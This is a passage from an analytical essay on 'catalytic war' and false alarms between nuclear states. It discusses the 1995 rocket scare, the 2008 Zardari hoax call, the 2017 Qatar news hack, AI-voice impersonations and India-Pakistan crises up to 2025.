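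Calm relations help, but an attack can revive suspicion in minutes. Podvig cites an American fighter pilot who took off on 11 September 2001, when relations with Moscow were fairly good. Seeing the Pentagon on fire, the pilot thought of Russian cruise missiles and concluded that "the bastards snuck one by us". For a moment at least, the pilot blamed Russia for a third party's attack.

The 1995 rocket led to a similar mistake without any attack. Norway was in the position of a third party, and for a few minutes some Russian officers seem to have blamed the United States for Norway's rocket. But the Norwegians weren't trying to deceive anyone and hadn't timed the launch to coincide with a crisis. A catalyst would act during a crisis and try to falsify the data used to check the first warning as well as the warning itself. We therefore can't infer from the good outcomes of these accidents how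 well the same people would cope with deliberate deception. Such deception would also be hard to carry out, since producing false signs of an attack on radar and infrared satellites at the same time is far more difficult than confusing a single radar.

### Launch notices and a centre nobody built

Launch notices address the cause of the 1995 scare most directly. The 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give at least 24 hours' notice of their long-range missile tests. Several governments wanted wider arrangements after 1995. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2001), Russia proposed a global missile control system in 1999, and France proposed advance notice of launches. In 2002 many countries adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, whose members announce ballistic missile and space rocket launches. More than 140 states have now joined, though China and Pakistan have not. India and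 Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests.

In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced a more ambitious plan to let Russian and American officers look at warning data together. Officers from both countries worked together in a temporary centre in Colorado over New Year 2000, in case the date change upset their computers. In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) includes among its aims the need to "minimize the consequences of a false missile attack warning". According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the centre would also have kept the two countries' launch notices.

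The project soon stalled. In about 2001 a Pentagon official quoted by Fox News explained that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction work. The official still hoped the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002. It never opened, and by 2026 the two governments had shown no sign of reviving it.

In 1995 such a centre might have helped, because American officers in Moscow could have shown their Russian colleagues at once that the launch came from Andøya and not from a submarine. But Podvig doubts that a centre would make an accident less likely overall. If one side's sensors detected an attack and the other side's data showed nothing, its officers might suspect the other side of hiding something, especially in a crisis. He has similar doubts about helping Russia repair its warning system, since operators who trust a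 system more are less likely to question a false alarm. He would rather have both countries quietly keep their missiles off alert most of the time, which would give leaders the time Schelling wanted them to have.

The launch notices have lasted better than the centre. When Russia suspended its part in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it promised to keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement, which does not depend on that treaty. In November 2024 it warned the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. But Chatham House found that Norway and Russia still had no risk reduction centres like those linking Washington and Moscow. Rockets bigger than the Black Brant now launch from Andøya, and the German company Isar Aerospace sent one into orbit in September 2026.

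## Fabricated statements that moved governments: 2008, 2016 and 2017

In 1995 Russian radars tracked a real rocket, but a catalyst may not need to launch anything if a government will act on a false statement alone. Governments have done so at least three times since 2008. In 2008 Pakistan put its air force on alert after a phone call from an impostor. In 2016 its defence minister reminded Israel of Pakistan's nuclear weapons in response to a fabricated Israeli threat. In 2017 four Arab states broke off relations with Qatar twelve days after hackers published an invented speech by its ruler.

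### The call to President Zardari

On Friday 28 November 2008, gunmen from Pakistan were in the third day of an attack on Mumbai that killed about 170 people. That evening, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's new president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister. Zardari spoke in conciliatory terms, but the caller ignored this and threatened military action unless Pakistan immediately acted against the people behind the attack. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn published the first detailed account of the call a week later.

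Under Pakistan's procedure for such calls, staff were supposed to note the caller's purpose and number, check with the foreign ministry and the high commission (the embassy), and only then ring back. According to Dawn's sources, senior members of the president's staff skipped these steps because of the tension over Mumbai and put the caller through.

Many in the president's office concluded that India was preparing for war and advised the prime minister to return from Lahore at once. The foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, was visiting Delhi and had a seat on a scheduled flight home the next evening, but they sent the air force chief's plane to fetch him early that morning. Fighters patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi with live ammunition. Security officials told journalists that the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical, and one raised the possibility of moving tens of thousands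 of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

Pakistan's response fits the earlier arithmetic about striking first. Suppose its leaders had put the chance of an imminent Indian attack at 20%, and thought a threatening call three times as likely if India really was about to attack. Their estimate would then rise to

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43%.

That is below the 60% threshold for striking first, but enough to justify an air force alert. The call should probably not have counted for much more, since a government planning a surprise attack has little reason to warn its target. The next exchange was perhaps more dangerous, because Indian officials might notice armed Pakistani fighter jets on patrol and knew of no threat from their own side that would explain them.

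### How Washington exposed it

The hoax was exposed because Pakistan asked other governments for help. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, later interviewed American officials for *The Unfinished Crisis*, a study of how they handled the Mumbai attacks. One White House staffer had heard from a foreign diplomat that Mukherjee had threatened to start a war the next day. American officials worried that Pakistan, fearing an attack, might strike first.

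Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, thought the report sounded wrong and tried to telephone Mukherjee. At first she couldn't reach him, and she remembered wondering, "Is he avoiding my call because they are preparing for war?" When they spoke, Mukherjee denied threatening Zardari and pointed out that he was in Calcutta, where he was unlikely to be if he were preparing for war. A guilty minister would have denied it too, so his whereabouts were better evidence, as Khrushchev's presence in New York had been during the false alarm of 1960. The tension had eased by late Saturday, about a day after the call to Zardari, but President Bush still sent Rice to both capitals.

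The same man had apparently tried the White House switchboard, where staff found the call suspicious and did not put it through to Bush. Somebody also tried to reach Rice, but the State Department's operations centre stopped that call. The impostor seems to have got through elsewhere because one office made an exception.

We can be fairly sure that the call and the alert both happened. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a diplomat with knowledge of the exchanges told Reuters that Dawn's report was true. The American officials' memories broadly agree with it. One former White House official told the Stimson Center that the fake call "changed everything".

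But Pakistan may also have misread a genuine conversation. Mukherjee had spoken to Qureshi by telephone that same evening, and both governments said publicly that he had made no threats. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, however, Rice recalled in her memoir that Mukherjee told her he had said the Pakistanis were "leaving us no choice but to go to war", and that Qureshi had taken his stern words the wrong way. If she remembered correctly, a real warning and a fake one reached Islamabad within hours of each other, and the impostor was only partly to blame for the alarm.

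### Who made the call

Pakistan did not accept at first that it had been fooled. Its information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that officials had verified the call and that the caller ID showed an official number at India's external affairs ministry. Dawn (2008) pointed out that she avoided the question of whether Mukherjee had been on the line. Mukherjee (2008) found it worrying that a neighbouring state might even consider acting on a hoax. He accused people in Pakistan of using the affair to distract from the attack on Mumbai. After his denial, Pakistani officials still told The Washington Times (2008) that the call had come straight from the Indian government.

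India added to the confusion. On 1 December an Indian diplomat told the Americans that Mukherjee really had phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser denied it later that day, and on 3 December the diplomat changed her account, as US Embassy New Delhi's *Mukherjee-Zardari Call Did Not Take Place* (2008) records. The ambassador suspected an innocent mistake, because Mukherjee's office had prepared talking points in case Zardari rang. The mistake is more surprising because India already knew that an impostor was making calls. According to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, India's top diplomat had discussed hoax calls to the State Department with the ambassador on 29 November and asked for any Indian phone numbers so that India could investigate.

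A year later, unnamed investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant then in a Pakistani prison over the 2002 kidnapping and murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a secret mobile phone in his cell, first to call Mukherjee's office pretending to be Zardari, and then to call Zardari, and later Pakistan's army chief, pretending to be Mukherjee. By this account, the call from the Indian ministry's number came from Indian officials trying to check whether the earlier caller was really Zardari. If so, Pakistan drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate caller ID, much as a government could correctly match a bomb's plutonium to its source and still blame the wrong party if the plutonium had been stolen.

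The best evidence for this story is the two handsets and more than a dozen SIM cards that intelligence officers found when they raided the prison on 29 November. A senior prison official confirmed to Dawn that some of these had come from Sheikh. The talking points in Mukherjee's office are also consistent with the ministry believing that Zardari had just tried to call, though an Indian official would have had reason to prepare them anyway.

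The evidence for the rest is much weaker. India told the Americans that nobody had called from the ministry's numbers and hinted that someone had faked the caller ID. Pakistan's army spokesman did not believe that an impostor had got through to the army chief. *Omar Saeed Sheikh*, an article in the Pakistani magazine Newsline, reports that its writer's first instinct was to dismiss the story as "an absurd fantasy". The investigators also claimed to have solved the case within hours, yet a week later Pakistan's information minister was still insisting that the call had come from the Indian number. Either the intelligence agencies had not told the civilian government, or the investigators' account became neater with time.

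Sheikh is therefore only a plausible suspect. If he did it, he came closer than anyone else in these three cases to being a catalyst in the full sense, because the investigators said he wanted to raise tension between two nuclear-armed states and he belonged to neither government. He would have needed only a mobile phone, whereas Kahn's fanatic needed $100,000 for a bomb. He would also have had little to fear from discovery, because he had already been sentenced to death.

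### The Israeli threat of 2016

On 20 December 2016, a website called AWD News published a fake story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops into Syria. The story was carelessly written. According to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016), the headline attributed the threat to the defence minister, but the first paragraph attributed it to Moshe Ya'alon, who no longer held the job. NDTV reported that another headline on the site was about Hillary Clinton staging a military coup against Donald Trump.

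Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter on 23 December that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". The next day Israel's defence ministry tweeted that the story was "totally fictitious", as Khaosod English's *Fake News Story Sets off Israel-Pakistan Twitter Feud* (2016) reported.

The matter ended there, and several things made that likely. Israeli officials knew their minister had made no such threat, so they could see at once that Asif's tweet was a mistake, and they answered it with a correction instead of a warning of their own. Because Pakistan does not recognise Israel, the correction may have arrived faster on Twitter than it would have through diplomats. The supposed threat applied only if Pakistan sent troops to Syria. The two countries share no border and were not in a crisis with each other, and there is no sign that Pakistan's armed forces acted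 on the story.

NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, cites the episode as an example of false information deceiving a national decision-maker, and calls the tweet a nuclear threat. That seems a little strong for one sentence recalling a well-known fact. Still, Asif was the defence minister of a nuclear state, and he publicly answered a nuclear threat without asking his own officials whether it was real.

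Two years later, Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* identified AWD News as one of more than 70 websites in an operation based in Iran. Reuters linked the sites through shared registration details and material from a Tehran agency, but couldn't establish whether the Iranian government was behind them. Asif learned of the Iranian connection only when Reuters contacted him, and called the affair "a learning experience".

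The Iranian operation that led Pakistan and Israel to exchange words about nuclear weapons was probably not an attempt at catalytic war. AWD News published in four languages for about 12,000 visitors a month, and there is no sign that its operators were aiming at Asif or expected a minister to reply. A site producing propaganda in bulk may be able to get a reaction from a nuclear state without trying to, which is more worrying than a deliberate attempt.

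### The speech the emir never gave

The 2017 deception took much more preparation. On 19 April, hackers entered the computer system of the state-run Qatar News Agency. They collected staff passwords, which let them publish stories as the agency's journalists did, and made a last check on 20 May. Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* (2017) reports this chronology, which comes from Qatari officials.

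At 00:13 on 24 May, a report appeared on the agency's website about a speech by the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, at a military ceremony the day before. The emir attended the ceremony, but witnesses confirmed that he gave no speech. According to the report, he called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised Hamas, remarks that would anger Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. False quotations also appeared on the agency's social media accounts and in a ticker beneath its video of the ceremony.

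The BBC's *The online war between Qatar and Saudi Arabia* reports that Saudi and Emirati television channels were discussing the speech within minutes. The report disappeared from the agency's site after about half an hour, according to MEMRI, which translates Middle Eastern media. Qatar says it had alerted regional broadcasters within 45 minutes, but the Saudi channels kept repeating the quotations. According to Middle East Eye, the Saudi-owned channel Al Arabiya argued that the story could not be a hack because it had appeared on so many platforms at once. Posting to that many platforms might be hard for an amateur, but someone with the staff's passwords could do it.

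Within days Saudi Arabia had blocked at least eight Qatari-funded news websites, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2017), and the Emirates and Bahrain had blocked others. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar. They expelled Qatari citizens, stopped trade and closed their airspace, and Saudi Arabia shut Qatar's only land border. Later that month they gave Qatar ten days to meet thirteen demands, including the closure of its television network, Al Jazeera. Qatar refused, and Al Jazeera was still broadcasting when the blockade ended at a summit in Saudi Arabia in January 2021.

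### Who was behind the hack

The FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency helped with the Qatari investigation. The interior ministry's *Statement on Piracy Crime on Qatar News Agency Website* (2017) gave preliminary findings, which confirmed that the hackers had installed a file in April and used it on 24 May, but did not identify them. In July Qatari investigators said they had traced an internet address linked to the hack, and an iPhone, to the Emirates. They told The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, that the news agency's website had been opened about 45 times from two locations in the Emirates just after the false report appeared.

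A Qatari government spokesman later said that Emirati visits spiked in the hour before the hack, in the Government Communications Office's *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*. The timing matters because many people might rush to read a sensational story once it appeared, but only someone who expected it would keep checking beforehand. The two statements may describe separate bursts of traffic. In either case, Qatar was both the victim and the main source of the technical evidence.

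The Washington Post published the most important outside evidence in July, in a story that also ran as The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. Unnamed American intelligence officials said that on 23 May, the day before the false report, senior members of the Emirati government had discussed the plan and how to carry it out. The officials did not know whether the Emirates had done the hacking or paid someone else to do it. The Emirati ambassador in Washington called the story false and said his country had "no role whatsoever". The foreign affairs minister, Anwar Gargash, also denied it in a talk in London, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017).

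American investigators had earlier suspected Russian hackers, which Russia denied. Both accounts could be right if the Emirates hired Russian hackers, but nobody has published proof of that. Turkey arrested five suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Qatar news agency hack*, but the arrests did not settle who had ordered the hack. The case against the Emirates is fairly strong but incomplete. It rests on anonymous officials describing secret intelligence and on Qatari evidence that points the same way.

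### Cause or pretext

The quarrel predated the hack by years. In 2013 Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain had accused Qatar of sheltering their dissidents, supporting the Muslim Brotherhood and using its media against them, and a 2014 agreement had not really settled the dispute. Ünver (2017), in *Can Fake News Lead to War?*, found that tweets calling for a break with Qatar showed signs of advance preparation. He cited the media scholar Marc Owen Jones, who dated the campaign's preparations to mid-April, before the hackers are believed to have entered the agency's system. Jones (2019), in *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends*, concluded that automated Twitter accounts had mainly spread the blockading countries' propaganda.

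Ünver compared the affair with the sinking of the USS *Maine* in 1898, when American newspapers printed a fabricated telegram implying sabotage shortly before the war with Spain. He thought the intention to escalate already existed in both cases, and that the false reports may or may not have affected the decision. The political science site Good Authority gives the hack a larger role, calling it the first recorded cyberattack to provoke a "protracted international crisis".

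*Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the quotations a pretext. Qatar has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is probably right. Governments that believed the speech would have had some reason to reconsider after Qatar denied it, and again when investigators confirmed the hack two days into the blockade, but the blockade went on for another three and a half years. The demand to close Al Jazeera was about an old grievance and would have made as much sense without the speech.

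The hack may still have influenced the timing of the blockade and helped to justify it to the public. Donald Trump had just visited Riyadh, and the day after the boycott began he claimed some of the credit for it. His support probably did more than the hack to persuade the four governments that they could get away with it. They also had strong reasons not to go further, since Qatar hosted more than 10,000 American troops and the Turkish parliament quickly approved sending more Turkish soldiers there.

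If the Emirates ordered the hack, it was a false flag by a belligerent, like Kahn's "arranged accidents", and not a catalytic plot. But the American officials did not know whether Saudi Arabia was involved. The Emirates might conceivably have tricked the Saudis into a confrontation that both then joined, but the Saudis hardly look like victims, since their channels kept broadcasting the speech after Qatar's denial.

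### Why the fastest correction failed

| | 2008 call | 2016 story | 2017 hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | A telephone call to the president | An obscure website, then Twitter | A state news agency's own website and accounts |
| Time to correction | About a day | One day after Asif's tweet, four after the story | 45 minutes |
| Prior hostility | Very high, with an attack still under way | No diplomatic relations, but no crisis | A feud dating back to at least 2013 |
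| Who gained if people believed it | Perhaps militants who wanted a war | Perhaps Iran, slightly | The states that wanted to isolate Qatar |
| What governments did | Air force alert and emergency diplomacy | One public nuclear reminder | A blockade of three and a half years |

Qatar corrected the lie much faster than anyone did in the other two cases, but suffered by far the worst consequences. A correction helps only if the government receiving it wants to know the truth. Zardari did not want a war with India, and Asif had nothing to gain from a quarrel with Israel. Rowen had seen a similar common interest between Washington and Moscow.

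A catalyst's lie to two governments that don't want to fight has to hold up when they check it, and in 2008 it held up for about a day. The lie hardly has to hold up at all if one government is looking for an excuse to fight, though that government might well have found another excuse. The hardest case is in between, when a leader fears a war but has only minutes to decide. Mukherjee took a while to return Rice's calls, and a frightened government with ten minutes of warning might have decided before he called back.

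Hostility also affected how plausible the lie had to be. The threat to Zardari was believable because many Indians were demanding action against Pakistan, and the emir's supposed remarks resembled views his neighbours already attributed to him. The Israeli story was far less plausible but still persuaded Asif, so we shouldn't assume that a fabrication has to be plausible to work.

### Synthetic voices and faces

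AI has since made impersonation easier. In mid-June 2025 someone using an artificial voice posed as Marco Rubio, the American Secretary of State, on the messaging app Signal. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The likely aim was to obtain information or access to accounts. On 3 July the State Department warned all its embassies and consulates (Fortune, 2025). No government is known to have changed its policy because of the messages, so the case shows how easily an impostor can now approach foreign ministers, but not whether they would believe a threat.

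Another clip began circulating that month, on 15 June, while Israel and Iran were at war. In it, Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian general, appeared to say that Pakistan would answer an Israeli nuclear attack on Iran with a nuclear attack on Israel. Dawn reported that viewers had noticed a watermark from Veo, Google's video generator, and Daily Pakistan's *No, Pakistan didn’t threaten Israel with Nuclear Attack* reported that the original interview contained no such promise. Both points come from press reports, so it is less certain that AI made the clip than that Pakistan denied its content.

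Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate on 16 June that Pakistan had made no statement about a nuclear strike on Israel. Asif, who was defence minister again and had been fooled by the same kind of story in 2016, also publicly denied that Pakistan's weapons were for anyone else's defence. In The Media Line's *Pakistan Denies Rumors of Nuclear Strike Against Israel*, a Pakistani security official said that Indian social media activists had spread such claims to "drag Pakistan into a war". That is an accusation of attempted catalytic war, but the official was unnamed and was accusing Pakistan's usual enemy only weeks after the two countries had been fighting.

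Such clips continue to appear. Geo Fact Check's *Video claiming to show Trump warning Pakistan over US-Iran tensions* traced a fake from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran to footage of a Trump press conference in May 2025. One post of the fake had about 78,000 views, and there is no sign that a government acted on it.

The technology seems to have changed the number of possible attempts more than the result of any one of them. The caller of 2008 apparently tried several offices and got through to one, perhaps two. Suppose each office has only a 2% chance of making the same mistake as Zardari's staff. With fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

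1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

The attempts would not really be independent, because a failed call can prompt a warning to everyone else, like the State Department's cable. An impostor who tried all fifty within an hour would leave less time for such warnings.

A synthetic voice can fool an official who relies on recognising the speaker. Calling back on an independently obtained number, the step Zardari's staff skipped, works as well against a perfect imitation as against a bad one, though it takes time and someone has to answer. Leaders who have learned to distrust voices and videos may also hesitate over a genuine message, including the kind of reassurance Rice obtained from Mukherjee.

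## Militant attacks and India's military responses, 2001 to 2025

The hoax call to President Zardari caused alarm because gunmen were killing people in Mumbai at the time. Militant attacks like the one in Mumbai are the best real test of whether a group outside both governments can make two nuclear powers fight. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Militant attacks have since caused several crises between them, and India's response has grown from moving troops to firing cruise missiles. None of these crises has led to the use of nuclear weapons. India says the militants work for Pakistan, which Pakistan denies, so the two countries disagree about whether a third party was involved at all.

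| | 2001–02 | 2008 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Parliament in Delhi, 9 killed | Mumbai, about 170 killed | Paramilitary convoy at Pulwama, 40 killed | Tourists at Pahalgam, 26 killed |
| Whom India blamed | Lashkar-e-Taiba, Jaish-e-Mohammed and Pakistan | Lashkar-e-Taiba and Pakistan | Jaish-e-Mohammed and Pakistan | The Resistance Front, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Pakistan |
| Early evidence | The attackers' phone records | A captured gunman and intercepted calls | Jaish-e-Mohammed's own claim | Very little made public |
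| First Indian strike | None | None | After 12 days | After 15 days |
| Targets and weapons | None | None | One alleged camp, bombed from the air | Nine alleged militant sites, then military bases; missiles, drones and artillery |
| Nuclear signalling | Missile tests and stated red lines | None | A meeting of Pakistan's nuclear command | A meeting announced, then denied |
| Ending | Troops withdrew after ten months | Diplomacy and a Pakistani crackdown | Pakistan freed a captured pilot | Ceasefire after four days |

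### Two crises without an Indian strike

After the attack on parliament on 13 December 2001, India sent nearly 800,000 troops towards the border, and Pakistan mobilised too. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) covers this and later crises mainly from Pakistan's side (Moeed Yusuf was its national security adviser until 2022). Yusuf and Zeb report that India planned a commando raid for January 2002 but called it off. Pakistan's leader, Pervez Musharraf, banned several militant groups that month, and the United States pressed India to de-escalate. In May militants killed 31 people at Kaluchak in Jammu, including soldiers' families, and many observers again expected war. The Kaluchak attack was the kind of second shock Schelling had worried about, one that arrives while both sides are still on alert.

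Nuclear signalling was more open in this crisis than in any of the later ones. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use it if India took a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it politically. In late May Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days. Yusuf and Zeb read Kidwai's list as reassuring because it described extreme circumstances. That is fair for the territorial and military conditions, but the economic and political ones are vague enough to cause trouble. The military hotline went unused throughout the crisis, although the two governments still exchanged their annual lists of nuclear sites on 1 January.

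In 2008 India had much better evidence. Police captured one of the ten Mumbai gunmen alive, and intelligence agencies had recorded the handlers in Pakistan giving orders by telephone. India suspended peace talks but did not mobilise its army. Pakistan's national security adviser recalled that its leaders saw a "50-60 percent chance" of Indian military action, and they had already chosen military sites to hit in response. Pakistan began a crackdown on Lashkar-e-Taiba in early December. The two countries' directors general of military operations spoke on 28 December, and the immediate crisis was over. Of the four attacks in the table, Mumbai killed by far the most people and left the clearest evidence, yet India used no force.

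### Uri and Balakot

India's restraint ended in September 2016. Militants killed 19 soldiers at a camp in Uri, and 11 days later India announced that its special forces had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, to attack militants. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened and took foreign diplomats to see the area. Having denied the raid, Pakistan had nothing to retaliate for. But the Indian government had publicly taken credit for it, which made it harder for India to respond less forcefully to the next attack.

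On 14 February 2019, a local man drove a car bomb into an Indian security convoy at Pulwama, killing 40 people by the usual count and 44 according to Yusuf and Zeb. Pakistan hinted that India had arranged the bombing. On 26 February, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp near Balakot. It was India's first air attack on undisputed Pakistani territory since the 1971 war. India said it had killed more than 350 terrorists, but satellite images showed little damage. Pakistan's leaders waited for daylight to find out what India had hit. The next day, by Pakistan's account, its aircraft deliberately dropped their weapons near Indian military targets rather than on them. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot.

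Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, met that day. The military's spokesman said, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means." Meanwhile, India prepared to fire missiles. Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner in Islamabad, later said this threat got the pilot released, but Pakistan called the release a peace gesture.

Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that his Indian counterpart woke him to say that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike. American diplomats then had to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Yusuf and Zeb know of no public evidence that Pakistan began such preparations in any of these crises. If both accounts are right, Indian officials feared a nuclear attack that Pakistan was not preparing, even though no third party had forged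 evidence of one.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 25 tourists and a local man in a meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, which India considers a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack online, then withdrew the claim and blamed hackers. India blamed Pakistan. *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary's reconstruction of the crisis for the Stimson Center, says most foreign governments accepted the accusation because of Pakistan's record, although India had published very little evidence.

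The day after the attack, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers that Pakistan depends on. Pakistan denied involvement in the attack, called for an independent investigation and said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. Pakistan had said in 2002 that losing the treaty would be the kind of economic strangulation on Kidwai's list.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it associated with militants. Seven were in or near Pakistani Kashmir. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deep in Punjab, the heartland of Pakistan's army. India hit those two with weapons including cruise missiles, which it had never used against Pakistan before. It avoided military targets and called the strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistan reported that 40 civilians had died, while India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts India's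 figure because Pakistan had two weeks to empty the buildings.

Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft that night, and there is good evidence that India lost several. India's defence chief, Anil Chauhan, later admitted losses but did not say how many. The fighting could have stopped there, since both governments had a success to show their publics.

The next night, according to India, Pakistan sent drones against 15 places. India responded with drones that home in on radars, and said it had knocked out an air defence radar in Lahore. But Pakistan denied sending any drones, so the Pakistani public saw the Indian response as a fresh attack. This denial raised tensions, whereas one in 2016 had calmed them. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* counts 36 Indian locations in the next round of Pakistani attacks.

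The heaviest exchange came on the night of 9–10 May. India struck at least 11 military sites, including the Nur Khan air base outside Islamabad, which is just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld that this strike "left us with no option but to retaliate". Pakistan used larger drones and fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, but little damage was visible afterwards.

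India may also have hit a suspected nuclear site by mistake. In May 2025 its air force denied striking the Kirana Hills near Sargodha, where Pakistan is rumoured to store nuclear weapons, and Clary found almost no evidence of a strike. In August 2026 Chauhan, who had since retired, said that an Indian drone searching for radars "may have" come down there after failing to find one, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). If he is right, the weapon landed there because it was running out of fuel, at a time when India believed it was carefully controlling the escalation.

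### The nuclear meeting and the ceasefire

At 7:30 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May, Reuters reported that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Around 8:00, the State Department published a summary of a call between Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. Around 10:30, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that no meeting had been scheduled. The Stimson Center account suggests that Pakistan may have dropped the meeting to give ceasefire talks more time. The announcement of the meeting may also have prompted Rubio's call, in which case it worked much as Narang's catalytic posture is supposed to.

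US officials were worried before India hit the air bases and before Pakistan announced the meeting. On 8 May Vice President J. D. Vance had called the war "fundamentally none of our business". But around noon on 9 May, Washington time, hours before the strikes, he telephoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi because of what officials called "alarming intelligence". They did not say what the intelligence was.

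Pakistan's director general of military operations first called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. Indian time and got no answer. They talked briefly at 1:15 p.m. and at 3:30 agreed on a ceasefire. President Trump announced it at 5:25, before either government did, and said it followed "a long night of talks mediated by the United States". Rubio added that the two countries would start broad talks at a neutral site.

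India denied agreeing to such talks and says the two militaries arranged the ceasefire directly. Since 1972, it has insisted on settling disputes with Pakistan without outsiders. Trump has repeatedly said that he prevented a nuclear war, including in his 2026 State of the Union address. Each side says the other asked for American help. Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador, writes in *War is not an option* (Geo News, 2026) that India urgently sought it, while an Indian journalist close to Modi's government wrote that Pakistan begged for it.

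The timings suggest that the United States did more to bring about the ceasefire than India admits, though less than Trump claims. Rubio seems to have won Munir's agreement and passed it on to Delhi, and Indian and Pakistani officers then settled the ceasefire over their own line. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Rubio told each government that the other would stop if it did.

### Proxies or third parties

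India regards Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed as instruments of the Pakistani state, which would make these attacks proxy warfare by one of the belligerents. Pakistan banned both groups in 2002 and denies directing them. If that denial is true, the groups are third parties and India has retaliated against the wrong state. After the Pahalgam attack, Pakistan also said that India had staged it to justify its strikes, which would make the attack a false flag by a belligerent. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials and found that the two countries' policy communities still disagreed about how the crisis had begun.

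The evidence of official Pakistani involvement is strongest for the Mumbai attack. David Headley, a Pakistani-American who scouted the targets, testified in Chicago in 2011 that an officer of Pakistan's military intelligence service had paid him and helped to plan the attack. His testimony implicates an officer but not necessarily the government, and in 2008 the US government had said publicly that it had no evidence of state complicity.

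India made its public case about the Pahalgam attack long after its strikes. In July 2026, its National Investigation Agency charged Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba (IANS, *NIA names LeT founder Hafiz Saeed in supplementary chargesheet*, 2026). The agency says forensic, digital and witness evidence links the gunmen to handlers in Pakistan (Manhotra, *NIA Charges Hafiz Saeed in Pahalgam Terror Attack, Exposes Pakistan's Cross-Border Conspiracy*, 2026). A court plans to try Saeed in his absence, so a defence lawyer may never test that evidence properly.

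Pakistan's false-flag claims have much less evidence to support them. Yusuf and Zeb point to at least 11 intelligence warnings before Pulwama that India failed to act on. But ignored warnings are common before successful attacks, so they are poor evidence that a government wanted the attack to happen.

A state can also have partial control over a group. An intelligence service may train and shelter militants for years without approving, or even knowing about, a particular attack. The state would then share the blame, but the militants could still be catalysts. This account seems at least as plausible as either government's version.

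### Whether the attackers wanted a war

The most direct claim that militants tried to start a war between India and Pakistan comes from the Pakistani journalist Syed Saleem Shahzad. In *Inside Al-Qaeda and the Taliban* (2011), he wrote that Ilyas Kashmiri, a militant commander allied with al-Qaeda, had reshaped the plan for the 2008 Mumbai attacks to start such a war, which would have forced Pakistan's army to stop fighting militants near the Afghan border. Shahzad had interviewed Kashmiri, but his account depends heavily on what militants told him.

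India's record of its interrogation of Headley lists more modest aims, such as stopping Lashkar-e-Taiba from losing fighters to rival groups. The attackers may also have wanted only a crisis, not a war. Khurshid Kasuri, Pakistan's foreign minister until 2007, has claimed that the two countries were close to a comprehensive peace deal before the Mumbai attacks, and the attacks ended that prospect without starting a war.

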